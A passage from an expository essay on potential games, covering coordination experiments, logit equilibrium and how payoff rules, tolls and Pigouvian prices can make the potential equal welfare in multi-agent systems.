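In a large group, the minimum falls if even one player chooses below it, but it rises only if everyone at the minimum chooses higher. If 14 players are above the minimum and each has a 5 per cent chance of undercutting it, the probability that it falls is 51 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the probability is 77 per cent. In the first costly treatment, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it could still fall. Across both costly treatments, it rose in only one of 102 rounds.

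Pairs behave differently because a player at the minimum knows they may be the only one keeping it low. In pairs with changing partners, players at the minimum raised their effort by 1.1 on average and players above it cut theirs by 1.0. These changes nearly cancel, which would explain the lack of a trend.

The same model covers a second set of experiments by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort and on how close each player was to it. One unusual choice rarely moves the median of nine people. In 27 series of rounds, the median never moved from its first-round value, which differed between groups, so the players' first choices decided which equilibrium they reached. We can't use the potential maximiser to predict the outcome of these games because they have no exact potential.

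Crawford adds an evolutionary argument about relative payoffs. Suppose everyone in a large group chooses effort 7 and one player drops to 6. That player's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20, but everyone else's falls to $1.10. If people copy whoever earns most, effort declines step by step, even though no player gains by lowering it. Only effort 1 is stable against such deviations in the large group, but all seven levels are stable when pairs are drawn at random from 14 to 16 people.

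All of these explanations predict low effort in large groups, so the original experiment does not distinguish between them. Their predictions differ more about how effort responds to its cost, b. A player who is sure of the others' minimum should match it whether b is a tenth of a or nine-tenths, so a theory based only on best replies to the last round predicts no effect of cost within that range. The potential maximiser, however, switches from the highest effort to the lowest when b rises above a/n.

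### Varying the cost of effort

People's choices are too irregular to match any single equilibrium exactly. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, therefore built the noise into the prediction. In their logit equilibrium, each player chooses efforts with logit probabilities, as in log-linear learning, but responds to the others' long-run distribution of choices instead of their current actions. For two players with a = 1, the distribution satisfies

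$$\mu f'(e) = f(e)\,\bigl(1 - F(e) - b\bigr),$$

where f is the density of efforts, F(e) is the probability of an effort of at most e, and μ is the amount of noise, the counterpart of 1/β. An extra unit of effort costs b and raises the minimum only if the partner's effort is higher, which has probability 1 − F(e). The bracket is therefore the expected gain from trying harder.

This equilibrium is unique even though the game without noise has a continuum of equilibria. It maximises what Anderson and colleagues call the stochastic potential, which is the expected potential plus μ times the entropy of the players' choices, a measure of how spread out they are. The long-run distribution of log-linear learning maximises the same sum when the players' choices may be correlated. As noise vanishes, the entropy term disappears, leaving only the ordinary potential. *Noisy Directional Learning and the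 Logit Equilibrium*, by the same three economists, shows how players could reach this equilibrium by adjusting their choices towards higher expected payoffs, with normally distributed errors. This process is stable in every potential game.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested how the cost of effort, b, affects the effort people choose. In each of six sessions, ten students at the University of Virginia played ten rounds, each with a new random partner, and chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each student earned the lower of the pair's two efforts in cents, minus b times their own effort. Three sessions used b = 1/4, below the threshold of one half, and three used b = 3/4, above it.

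All the sessions began near the middle of the range. By the last three rounds, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140 and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below 140.

| Cost of effort | Potential maximiser | Logit prediction | Average effort, last three rounds | Session averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 170 | 154 | 159 | 151, 166, 159 |
| 3/4 | 110 | 126 | 126 | 131, 112, 135 |

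All three low-cost sessions finished above all three high-cost ones, which would happen only one time in twenty if cost made no difference. This result counts against theories in which players simply match the last minimum. It fits better with Crawford's broader idea that people respond to uncertainty about one another, because the cost of effort determines how much they lose by aiming too high.

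The players moved towards the potential maximiser but did not reach it. In two further sessions of 20 rounds, effort did not move towards the ends of the range after the sixth or seventh round, so more time would probably not have closed the gap. In the logit model, the gap is due to noise. Goeree and Holt estimated the noise parameter μ at 7.4 cents. With b = 3/4 and a partner whose effort is certain, choosing 10 units more than the partner costs 7.5 cents, and choosing 10 units less costs 2.5 cents. At that level of noise, the low choice is about twice as likely as the high one, so errors lower effort but do not keep it at 110.

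The close fit for pairs is weaker evidence than it seems, because μ was estimated from the same choices. Using that estimate to predict play in other games is a better test. In groups of three, the threshold is one third, and the model predicted average efforts of 154 for a cost of 1/10 and 129 for a cost of 1/2. Average effort ended close to the prediction in the high-cost session. In the low-cost session, effort rose to the top of the range after the seventh round and stayed there, with no remaining noise.

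Goeree and Holt also ran a three-player game based on the median effort, designed to have a potential. The predicted efforts for costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 were 150, 140 and 130. Average efforts in the final rounds were 157 at the lowest cost, 136 and 138 in two sessions at the middle cost, and 113 at the highest. The model correctly predicts the direction of the cost effect in every case, but it doesn't capture the tendency of some groups to settle completely or explain why one high-cost session of pairs ended at 112 and another at 135.

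The threshold also fits an earlier finding by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer. With a cost of one half, coordination worsened most when groups grew from two players to three. At that cost, the potential is tied for two players and favours the lowest effort for three. Having three players does not by itself prevent good coordination, since Goeree and Holt's groups of three managed it when the cost was low.

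None of these results separates potential maximisation from risk dominance. The two criteria agree for pairs. For three players with two effort levels, low effort is risk-dominant under van Damme's formulas from the first section when b/a is above about 0.38, and it maximises the potential when b/a is above 0.33. The costs of 1/10 and 1/2 lie outside the range between these thresholds. With 15 players, the criteria disagree when b/a is between about 0.07 and 0.13, but van Huyck and colleagues used only the values 0 and 1/2.

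### Changing the players instead of the payoffs

People may care about their partners' earnings as well as their own. Chen and Chen (2011), in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, model this with a weight α on the other players' average payoff and 1 − α on one's own. For two players with a = 1, the potential becomes

$$\Phi(e) = \min(e_1, e_2) - b(1-\alpha)(e_1 + e_2).$$

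A higher minimum benefits both players equally, but a player who cares about the partner gives less weight to the cost of their own effort. With b = 3/4, the highest effort maximises the potential once α is above one third. When α is one half, each player in effect cares about the average of the two payoffs, so they have identical interests.

Chen and Chen tried to raise α by creating group loyalties. They recruited 216 people, nearly all students at the University of Michigan, for 18 sessions of 50 rounds, using Goeree and Holt's range of efforts and a cost of 3/4. In some sessions, a coloured card assigned each person to a group. In others, group members also chatted online to work out whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted two pictures. Participants then played only with members of their own group or only with members of the other group. Control sessions had no groups.

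Effort in the control sessions averaged about 139 over the 50 rounds and drifted downwards. People who had chatted and then played within their group averaged about 163, and all three of their sessions converged towards the highest effort. Coloured cards alone raised effort within groups by about 9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Contrary to the model's prediction, effort between members of different groups was not lower than in the control sessions. Eight of the 12 sessions with groups converged towards the highest effort, but only six of the 12 matched people within groups, so at least two of the eight matched members of different groups. Chen and Chen acknowledge that more frequent meetings might themselves encourage higher effort, since a participant met the same five or six people repeatedly in the group sessions but had 11 possible partners in the controls.

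A more recent test, Li's (2023) undergraduate thesis *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, varied what players knew about each other's costs. In it, 80 students at the University of Virginia played in pairs, in five parts of ten rounds each. The two players' costs were both high, both low, or one of each. Some players knew their partner's cost, and others knew only the distribution it came from. When the costs c₁ and c₂ differ, the potential at a common effort e is (a − c₁ − c₂)e, so a low-cost player with a high-cost partner may end up at low effort.

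Information about the partner mattered mainly at first. Players who didn't know their partner's cost began with similar efforts if their own costs were the same, then diverged as they gained experience with different partners. Li found that by the later rounds, the costs in a pair predicted effort better than what the players had been told.

Other experiments that Li reviews show that coordination depends on more than payoffs. In groups that had failed to coordinate, effort rose when the benefit from the group's minimum effort was increased, and a temporary bonus raised effort only while it lasted. Both results are consistent with people playing the potential maximiser. But effort also rose when players could both communicate and make commitments, and when they were shown everyone's choices, neither of which changes the potential. Large groups also coordinated well when they grew out of small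 groups that already did.

Myung and Romero (2013) also varied the cost of effort and, according to Li, found that players can end up with more combined welfare when the cost is high than when it is intermediate, because they settle on low effort sooner and waste less effort before they do.

Asheim and Yoo (2007) show that uncertainty about other people's payoffs cannot by itself explain why groups settle where they do if the players' private characteristics are independent of one another, because the range of equilibria returns to that of the original game as the uncertainty vanishes. Errors in judging one's own payoffs may matter more. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari found experimental support for a model in which small errors of this kind leave only one equilibrium, and attributed about half of the noise in people's strategic choices to them.

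### Foresight and robustness

Two lines of theory select the potential maximiser without assuming random mistakes. Hofbauer and Sorger studied large populations whose members can revise their actions only occasionally and correctly foresee how play will develop. If people discount the future little, the potential maximiser is the only state that such play can reach from any starting point and that it returns to after a small disturbance. In the stag hunt, suppose everyone hunts stag but expects all others to switch to hare when they can. Over the time the first reviser expects to be committed to a choice, half the population on average still hunts stag. Stag then yields 2 and hare yields 3, so people switch as expected. If everyone instead starts at hare and expects all others to switch to stag, the average and the payoffs are the same, so nobody switches. *Monotone methods for equilibrium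 selection under perfect foresight dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2008) extended this kind of selection to supermodular games with a looser form of potential. The other line concerns which equilibria survive slight doubts about the payoffs, including doubts that are correlated between players. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the original ones has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave as in the original equilibrium. Takashi Ui proved in 2001 that a unique potential maximiser is robust when every player whose payoffs differ from the original has one action that is best whatever the others do.

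## How can payoffs be designed so that the potential equals welfare?

In the games so far, the payoffs were fixed, and the potential matched welfare only by chance. But some payoffs can be designed. An engineer who programs a team of robots decides what each robot maximises, and a government can change drivers' payoffs by charging tolls. Either can make the potential equal to welfare by making each player's payoff equal to the difference that player makes to total welfare.

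### Distributed welfare games

Jason Marden and Adam Wierman described the engineer's problem in 2013 as a distributed welfare game. Each player chooses one or more resources, such as sites to watch. If S is the set of players who use resource r, they produce welfare $W_r(S)$ there. Total welfare is the sum over all resources:

$$W(a) = \sum_r W_r(S_r(a)),$$

where $S_r(a)$ is the set of players who use r at profile a.

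The designer chooses a distribution rule, which turns the welfare at a resource into payoffs for its users. A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the resources they use, so it does not depend on what happens at other resources. The designer often has to choose the rule before knowing which resources there will be or which ones each player can reach, so the rule has to work in many different games.

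W is now the designer's objective, which can differ from the sum of the payoffs. A rule is budget-balanced if the payoffs at every resource add up to the welfare produced there.

The table compares four rules discussed in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014). Under the Shapley rule, a player's payoff from a resource is the welfare they add when its users arrive one at a time, averaged over all orders of arrival. The weighted version gives some orders more weight in this average.

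| Rule | Pure equilibrium in every game? | Potential | Budget-balanced? | Values of $W_r$ needed for one payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | Yes if welfare depends only on the number of users, otherwise not always | In that case, the same as for Shapley | Yes | One |
| Marginal contribution | Yes | Exact, equal to W | Usually not | Two |
| Shapley | Yes | Exact, usually different from W | Yes | One for each subset of the users |
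| Weighted Shapley | Yes | Weighted | Yes | One for each subset of the users |

Shapley payoffs can be impractical to compute unless the welfare function has a simple form, because even 20 users of a resource form more than a million subsets. Weighted Shapley payoffs have another drawback, since log-linear learning may not select the maximiser of a weighted potential.

When players differ, equal shares can leave a game with no pure equilibrium. Suppose a skilled worker produces 2 at either of two sites and an assistant adds nothing. If they choose the same site, each gets 1. If they choose different sites, the worker gets 2 and the assistant gets 0. The assistant therefore keeps following and the worker keeps leaving, as in matching pennies. The other three rules pay the assistant nothing, so the assistant has no reason to follow.

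### Why marginal contributions make the potential equal to welfare

The marginal contribution rule pays each player the welfare that would vanish if that player left. Write $\varnothing$ for using no resource. Resources that player i does not use produce the same welfare with or without i, so the player's payoffs from all resources add up to

$$u_i(a) = W(a) - W(\varnothing, a_{-i}).$$

The second term depends only on the others' actions. If player i switches from $a_i$ to $b_i$ while the others stay put, it cancels:

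$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = W(b_i, a_{-i}) - W(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Welfare W is an exact potential for the game if, whenever one player changes action, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as W. Payoffs can be designed this way for any welfare function. Every welfare maximiser is then an equilibrium, and log-linear learning selects the welfare maximisers as the noise vanishes.

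No other distribution rule of this kind gives Φ = W. If the potential is W, player i's payoff must be W(a) plus a nonstrategic part $d_i(a_{-i})$. A player who uses no resource gets nothing, so $d_i(a_{-i}) = -W(\varnothing, a_{-i})$.

Sometimes a player cannot be absent, as when a robot has to stand somewhere. The designer can then pick any baseline action for the player and subtract the welfare it would give. The subtracted term still depends only on the other players' actions, so the potential is again W. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) uses this version.

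### Two agents and two sites

Suppose two agents each choose one of two sites to watch. The first site is worth 1 and the second 0.4, and a second watcher at the same site adds nothing.

| Profile | Equal-share payoffs | Potential under equal shares | Marginal contributions | Welfare, and potential under marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the first site | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
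| One at each site | 1 and 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 and 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Both at the second site | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 |

Under equal shares, an agent at the second site can move to the first and get 0.5 instead of 0.4. Both agents therefore end up at the first site, and welfare is 1. This is the only equilibrium, so a different learning rule could not raise welfare. Under marginal contributions, an agent who duplicates the other's work gets nothing and gains by moving away. The agents therefore choose different sites, and welfare is 1.4.

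Setting payoffs to marginal contributions does not remove every bad equilibrium. Suppose the first agent can watch site A, worth 0.5, or site B, worth 1, and the second can watch B or site C, worth 0.1. Welfare is highest, at 1.5, with the first agent at A and the second at B. But there is another equilibrium with the first at B and the second at C, where welfare is 1.1. Moving to A would cut the first agent's payoff from 1 to 0.5, and moving to B would cut the second's from 0.1 to 0. Agents who move only when it improves their payoffs can stop there, whereas log-linear learning selects the better equilibrium.

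### Why the Shapley rule has a different potential

We can write any welfare function as a sum of contributions from groups of players. The contribution of group T, $q_T$, is the welfare its members produce together minus the contributions of all smaller groups within it. At the site worth 1, each agent alone contributes 1 and the pair contributes −1, because the site is still worth only 1 when both agents watch it.

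The Shapley rule splits each group's contribution equally among its members. When the last member of a group arrives, welfare changes by the whole contribution, but that member's payoff changes by only one share of it. The welfare and the potential at a resource used by the players in S are therefore

$$W(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} q_T, \qquad \Phi(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \frac{q_T}{|T|},$$

where |T| is the number of players in T. With both agents at the first site, welfare is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the potential is 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5. The Shapley rule charges each agent half of the duplication, while the marginal contribution rule charges each of them all of it.

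If welfare depends only on the number of users, the Shapley rule gives equal shares, and its potential is W(1) + W(2)/2 + W(3)/3 and so on up to the current number of users. In Anshelevich and colleagues' networks, users split the cost of each link equally, as the Shapley rule requires, which is why the harmonic number appears in the potential.

### Payments that do not add up

When both agents are at the first site, welfare is 1 and the marginal contribution rule gives each a payoff of 0. If two agents are both needed to carry a load worth 1, the whole value is lost if either leaves, so the rule gives each a payoff of 1, for a total of 2. In a four-player example from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, welfare is 1 and the marginal contributions add up to −11.

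This does not matter for robots, whose payoffs are just numbers in a program. But if the players are people and the payoffs are money, somebody has to cover any shortfall or keep any surplus.

The designer could instead give every player an equal share of the total welfare from all resources. This balances the budget and creates an identical-interest game, in which the potential is W/n. In the two-site example, each agent would get 0.7 when they split up. But the agent at the second site would receive part of the welfare the other agent produces, and each agent's payoff would depend on what happens at every site.

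If each player's payoff must come only from the resources that player uses and the budget must balance, the potential can be proportional to welfare only in special cases. One example is the network of Paarporn and colleagues, where all welfare comes from pairs and each partner gets half.

Requiring a balanced budget can lower equilibrium welfare. Suppose each of ten agents can watch either its own private site, worth 0.09, or a common site worth 1. If agents at the common site split its value equally, each gets at least 0.1, so all ten go there and welfare is 1. Welfare would be 1.81 if nine of them watched their private sites instead. With more agents and private sites worth slightly less than an equal share, equilibrium welfare approaches half the optimum. Unequal weights do not solve the problem in general. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a result by Marden and Wierman for a welfare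 function with diminishing returns: whatever weights the designer gives the Shapley rule, there is a game with this function whose best equilibrium achieves only half the optimal welfare.

### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues proved that requiring only a pure equilibrium, rather than a potential, does not give a designer a better rule if the equilibrium has to exist in every game, meaning for every set of resources and every choice of available actions.

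For any fixed set of welfare functions, if the budget need not balance, a payoff rule guarantees an equilibrium exactly when it is a generalised weighted Shapley rule for some function W′, the total that the rule actually pays out. "Generalised" means that the designer may also rank players in priority classes and give each group's contribution only to its highest-ranking members. If the budget must balance, W′ must equal the welfare function W.

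The marginal contribution rule fits this description too. At the site worth 1, it pays 1 to a lone agent and a total of 0 to a pair, which are the Shapley payoffs for a function worth 1 with one agent and 0 with two. Conversely, the Shapley rule for the site pays each agent their marginal contribution to the rule's own potential, which is 1 with one agent and 1.5 with two. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' second theorem expresses all the rules that guarantee equilibria as weighted marginal contributions to some function.

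All of these rules produce weighted potential games or a slight variation on them. This was unexpected, because potential games are only a small part of the games with pure equilibria. The proof constructs a game without a pure equilibrium for any other rule, much like the example of the worker and the assistant for equal shares.

The theorem allows other rules if the designer knows more about the game. Marden and Wierman found one for coverage games in which each player chooses a single resource. Shapley sharing no longer guarantees a pure equilibrium in the setting of *Compensation Design* (2026), where payments must stay within a budget and players bear private costs of taking part.

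### The wonderful life utility

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trace the marginal contribution rule to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied how to get many learning programs to serve a common goal. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls it the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born. An agent's payoff is the actual "world utility" (their term for W) minus what the world utility would be if the agent's action were fixed at zero.

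Wolpert and Tumer's main requirement was that a system be "factored", meaning that a change in an agent's action that raises its own payoff never lowers the world utility W. A "team game", in which every agent's payoff is W, meets this requirement, and so does any "difference utility", which subtracts from W a term that the agent's own action cannot affect. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes this whole family of payoffs, which have the form W(a) plus a nonstrategic part.

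Log-linear learning therefore behaves identically under all of them, but the choice matters for agents that know only the payoffs they have received. In a team game with a hundred agents, an agent's payoff can rise because it made a good move or because any of the other 99 did. Subtracting the welfare that would exist without the agent removes some of the noise from other agents' moves, as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains.

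A team game also needs more communication. In a data network, each router would have to know the throughput of the entire network at every step (*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, 2011).

Another member of the family, the "aristocrat utility", subtracts the average of W over the agent's possible actions. This average resembles the one that Candogan and colleagues use to define the nonstrategic component of a game. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the aristocrat utility is easier to learn from than the wonderful life utility but harder to calculate.

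### Tolls

A toll can do the same job when players impose costs on one another. Let ℓ(k) be the travel time of each driver on a road with k drivers, so that their total time is kℓ(k). The last driver to join raises the total by

$$k\,\ell(k) - (k-1)\,\ell(k-1) = \ell(k) + (k-1)\bigl(\ell(k) - \ell(k-1)\bigr).$$

The first term on the right is the driver's own travel time. The second is the delay the driver causes the other k − 1 drivers, which the driver would ignore without a toll. If every driver on the road pays a toll equal to the second term, each driver's travel time plus toll equals the amount by which their presence raises total travel time.

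Rosenthal's potential adds up costs as though the drivers had arrived one after another. With the toll, the cost of the j-th arrival is jℓ(j) − (j − 1)ℓ(j − 1). When these costs are summed over the k drivers on a road, the intermediate terms cancel and leave kℓ(k), so the potential equals the total travel time.

The road in the earlier example takes one minute for a single driver and two minutes each for a pair. The toll is zero for a single driver and equivalent to one minute of travel time for each of two drivers. When both drivers use the road, the toll raises the potential from 1 + 2 = 3 to 1 + 3 = 4, which equals their total travel time.

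The toll also corrects the earlier example, in which all 100 drivers take a road whose travel time in minutes equals its number of drivers, instead of a road that always takes 101 minutes. With 50 drivers on the first road, its toll is worth 49 minutes. Travel time plus toll is then worth 99 minutes for each of those drivers and 101 for each of the others, and nobody gains by switching. Total travel time falls from 10,000 minutes to the minimum of 7,550.

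The drivers do not gain unless they get the toll money back. Their travel time and tolls still total the equivalent of 10,000 minutes, because the tolls are worth 2,450 minutes, exactly the time saved. Welfare rises only if we count the toll revenue as a benefit to someone.

These tolls guarantee only that the best traffic pattern is an equilibrium. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that when the number of drivers is finite, the price of anarchy is higher with these tolls than without tolls.

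### Prices for unknown preferences

Charging people for the harm they do to others is an old idea in economics, associated with Arthur Pigou. In its standard form, the charge equals the harm done at the efficient outcome, which makes that outcome an equilibrium. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, points out that the planner has to know people's preferences to work out the efficient outcome, and that there may be other, worse equilibria.

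Sandholm's solution is to charge people for the effects their actions have now, whether or not the current outcome is efficient. In the model, each player's payoff has two parts. One depends on the player's action and on how many players choose each action, and the planner knows this part. The other is the player's private liking for each action, which the planner does not know. Players can also take an outside option, which has no price. A player who chooses any other action pays for the harm it causes others, or is paid for the benefit, compared with taking the outside option.

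A player's payoff after this payment is the total payoff of all players minus what the others would get if the player took the outside option. The subtracted amount does not depend on the player's action, so the potential is again the total payoff before payments. By Blume's result, players who follow log-linear learning with little noise spend nearly all their time at the efficient outcome, whatever their private preferences.

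We can apply this to the stag hunt by treating hare as the outside option. A hunter who joins a stag hunter raises the partner's payoff from 0 to 4, so the planner pays each hunter 4 if both hunt stag, and nothing otherwise. A hunter then loses 5 by leaving stag-stag and 3 by leaving hare-hare. The potential is therefore 5 at stag-stag, 3 at hare-hare and 0 at a mismatch. The potential equals welfare minus 3 at every profile, so log-linear learning now selects stag-stag.

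The planner doesn't need to know what a hare is worth to the hunters. If it were worth 4.5 to each, they would be better off both hunting hare, and the same payments would lead them to do so. But when both hunt stag, the payments total 8, as much as the hunters earn from the stag. Sandholm leaves such transfers out of welfare because the planner loses what the players gain.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is another way to deal with unknown preferences. People report their preferences, and the planner computes the best assignment and sets payments that make honest reporting optimal. Sandholm notes that the planner must then also ensure that everyone follows the assignment, which is difficult with thousands of drivers. With prices, drivers choose their own roads, and the planner needs to observe only how many use each one.

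In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm treats drivers as a continuous mass. If u is the traffic on a street and c(u) is its travel time, the toll is u c′(u), the amount of traffic times the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) uses the same tax. In both papers, it makes the potential equal to the total cost.

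In this model, the planner usually doesn't need noise to select the efficient outcome. As long as travel times do not level off too quickly as traffic grows (formally, u c″(u) > −2c′(u)), there is only one equilibrium, and any reasonable process in which drivers move towards routes with a lower sum of travel time and toll leads to it. The planner can start without knowing how many people commute and adjust the tolls as traffic changes. Once traffic settles, fixing the tolls at their final level is enough to bring it back after a disturbance. When players benefit from one another's choices, as in the stag hunt, there are typically several equilibria, so Sandholm's 2005 paper relies on noise to select the efficient one.

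Sandholm also shows that the tolls can be scaled down and combined with subsidies on streets where travel time responds little to traffic, so that drivers pay nothing overall and the potential stays proportional to welfare. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a road that takes u minutes when u drivers use it and one that always takes 100. Without tolls, everyone takes the first road and needs 100 minutes. In the efficient outcome, half the drivers take each road. A toll on the first road that reaches the equivalent of 25 minutes, together with an equal subsidy on the second, leads to this outcome and raises no revenue. Every driver's net cost is then equivalent to 75 minutes. This works only if the number of drivers is fixed, since tolls and subsidies may also affect who decides to drive.

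Singapore has charged drivers to enter its central city at peak hours since 1975, at first with window stickers that police checked. In 1998 it introduced electronic tolling, which can charge for specific road segments and vary the price with current traffic, as Sandholm's scheme requires.

### When agents lack information

To calculate its marginal contribution, an agent has to know who else is using the same resource. *Achieving Robust Performance using Minimal Communication in Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies coverage games in which each agent chooses one site and knows the choices of only some of the others.

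In the two-site example, agents who cannot observe each other both act as though they were alone and go to the site worth 1, as they do under equal shares. If only one of them is blind, the other moves to the second site and welfare is still 1.4. But a single blind agent can lower welfare if the other agent can reach only one site. Suppose the blind agent chooses between sites worth 1 and 0.9, and the other can reach only the site worth 1. Both go to that site, and welfare is 1 instead of 1.9.

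Partial information can also leave a game without a pure equilibrium (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025, *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*). For example, suppose three agents choose between two sites worth 1 each. The first observes only the second, the second only the third, and the third only the first. Each agent wants to avoid the site chosen by the agent it observes. With only two sites, at least one agent must share a site with the agent it observes, so some agent always wants to move. Welfare need not suffer, because if both sites are occupied at the start, these moves keep them both occupied.

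Singh and colleagues find numerically that, in coverage games with some blind agents, marginal contributions give the best worst-case guarantee of any rule of this kind. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) lets the designer give different agents different rules, including one for agents who cannot communicate.

These losses arise because the missing information matters a lot to the agent. Brown and colleagues asked whether losing unimportant information is harmless. In their model, the potential equals welfare, but Player 1 can no longer observe Player 2. Player 2's action changes Player 1's payoff by at most a small amount ε. Player 1 replaces the unknown payoff with a substitute, such as the highest, lowest or average payoff across Player 2's possible actions.

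They prove that, however small ε is, there is a game in which every reasonable substitute makes log-linear learning select profiles with almost none of the original welfare. This can happen even if all players have identical interests. An error of at most ε can reverse Player 1's ranking of two actions with nearly equal payoffs. Each wrong move may reduce welfare only slightly, but the losses can add up over many moves.

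Small games are safer because losses can add up over fewer steps. Brown and colleagues show that log-linear learning keeps at least a share 1 − 8ε(k − 1) of the optimal welfare, with the optimum scaled to 1, if a potential game has fewer than k profiles and the substitute lies between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. For ε = 0.001, this share is about 94 per cent with three players and two actions each. With seven such players, the game has 128 profiles and the bound no longer guarantees any welfare.

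In a game with a single equilibrium, a safe substitute always exists. It should favour only actions that would maximise the potential if the hidden player then chose the best action for the potential. But Player 1 may not know enough about the potential to calculate the substitute.

If all players have identical interests, a simpler remedy is to hide Player 2's action from all the other players, not only Player 1. If they all assume that Player 2 will do whatever is best for welfare, they again share one payoff function, which differs from true welfare by at most ε. Log-linear learning then selects profiles within ε of the optimum, so the group can do better when nobody observes Player 2 than when everyone except Player 1 does.

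## Is a potential equal to welfare always the best design?

If agents receive their marginal contributions, the potential equals welfare, so the best profile is an equilibrium and log-linear learning selects it. But worse equilibria can remain, and many simpler learning rules stop at the first equilibrium they reach. For agents who learn that way, a designer can guarantee a higher level of welfare in the worst case by using payoffs whose potential differs from welfare.

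### A bad equilibrium under marginal contributions

Suppose agent 1 can watch site X or site Y, worth 1 each, and agent 2 can watch X or a worthless site Z. A second agent watching the same site adds no value.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Marginal contributions | Equal shares | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| X | Z | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| X | X | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
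| Y | Z | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Under marginal contributions, if agent 1 is at X and agent 2 is at Z, neither gains by moving, because agent 1 would also get 1 at Y and agent 2 would get nothing for joining agent 1 at X. This equilibrium has half the best welfare.

Under equal shares, agent 2 gets 0.5 for joining agent 1 at X, which cuts agent 1's payoff to 0.5. Agent 1 then moves to Y for a payoff of 1, and welfare rises to 2. The agents reach the optimum because equal sharing rewards agent 2 for a move that does not itself raise welfare.

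The bad equilibrium in this example does not depend on ties. If Y is worth 0.99 and Z is worth 0.01, each agent would lose 0.01 by leaving that equilibrium, where welfare is 1.01 instead of 1.99. Setting both agents' payoffs to the total welfare would not help, since that changes only the nonstrategic parts of their payoffs.

Equal shares do worse in other games. In the previous section's example, ten agents chose a common site under equal shares, although nine of them had useful private sites. Under marginal contributions, every equilibrium of that game is optimal.

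### The 50 per cent guarantee

If welfare is submodular and never falls when agents cover more sites, any equilibrium under marginal contributions achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Submodular welfare has diminishing returns, meaning that adding sites to a larger covered set raises welfare by no more than adding the same sites to a smaller set within it. Adrian Vetta proved the one-half guarantee in 2002, and *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (Grimsman, Brown and Marden, 2022) gives a short version of the argument.

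Let s be an equilibrium and o an optimum. Suppose the agents could cover their sites in s and their sites in o at the same time. Welfare would be at least W(o). By submodularity, agent i's site in o would add no more to all the sites in s than to the other agents' sites alone. Therefore

$$W(o) \le W(s) + \sum_i \bigl[W(o_i, s_{-i}) - W(\varnothing, s_{-i})\bigr].$$

The bracket is the payoff that agent i would get by switching alone from $s_i$ to $o_i$. Since s is an equilibrium, this payoff is at most $u_i(s)$. Submodularity also implies that the marginal contributions at s add up to at most W(s), so W(o) ≤ 2W(s).

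The argument works whenever each agent's payoff is at least its marginal contribution and the payoffs add up to no more than welfare. Equal shares meet both conditions when agents cover sites, so they also guarantee half the optimum. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that the worst-case guarantee in Vetta's games stays at one half however much the players care about total welfare.

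The guarantee improves if returns diminish more slowly. Suppose each agent at a site independently detects an event there with probability p, and welfare is the expected value of the events detected. If each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to welfare, an exact formula in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) gives a price of anarchy of 1/(1 + p). The worst equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the optimal welfare when p = 1, two-thirds when p = 1/2 and about 91 per cent when p = 1/10.

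*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) points out that without submodularity, welfare at the worst equilibrium can be an arbitrarily small share of the optimum. Suppose two agents can either carry a load worth 100 together or each do a small job worth 1. If both do small jobs, neither can move the load alone, so neither switches and welfare stays at 2.

The 50 per cent guarantee also depends on agents seeing one another's choices. Grimsman, Brown and Marden put agents in the same group if they see each other and the same outsiders. With τ groups, the guarantee for Vetta's games as a whole is 1/(1 + τ). Among four agents, removing three of the twelve one-way links can put every agent in a separate group, which lowers the guarantee from 50 to 20 per cent. They also prove a better bound for marginal contributions and other rules under which an agent's payoff for an action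 never rises as it sees more of the other agents.

### Better worst equilibria, worse best ones

Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, worked out how much a designer must give up at the best equilibrium to improve the worst one. In their games, each agent watches one site, and welfare is the total value of the sites watched. When j agents watch a site worth v, each receives v·f(j). The designer chooses f, which must satisfy f(1) = 1 and must not increase with j.

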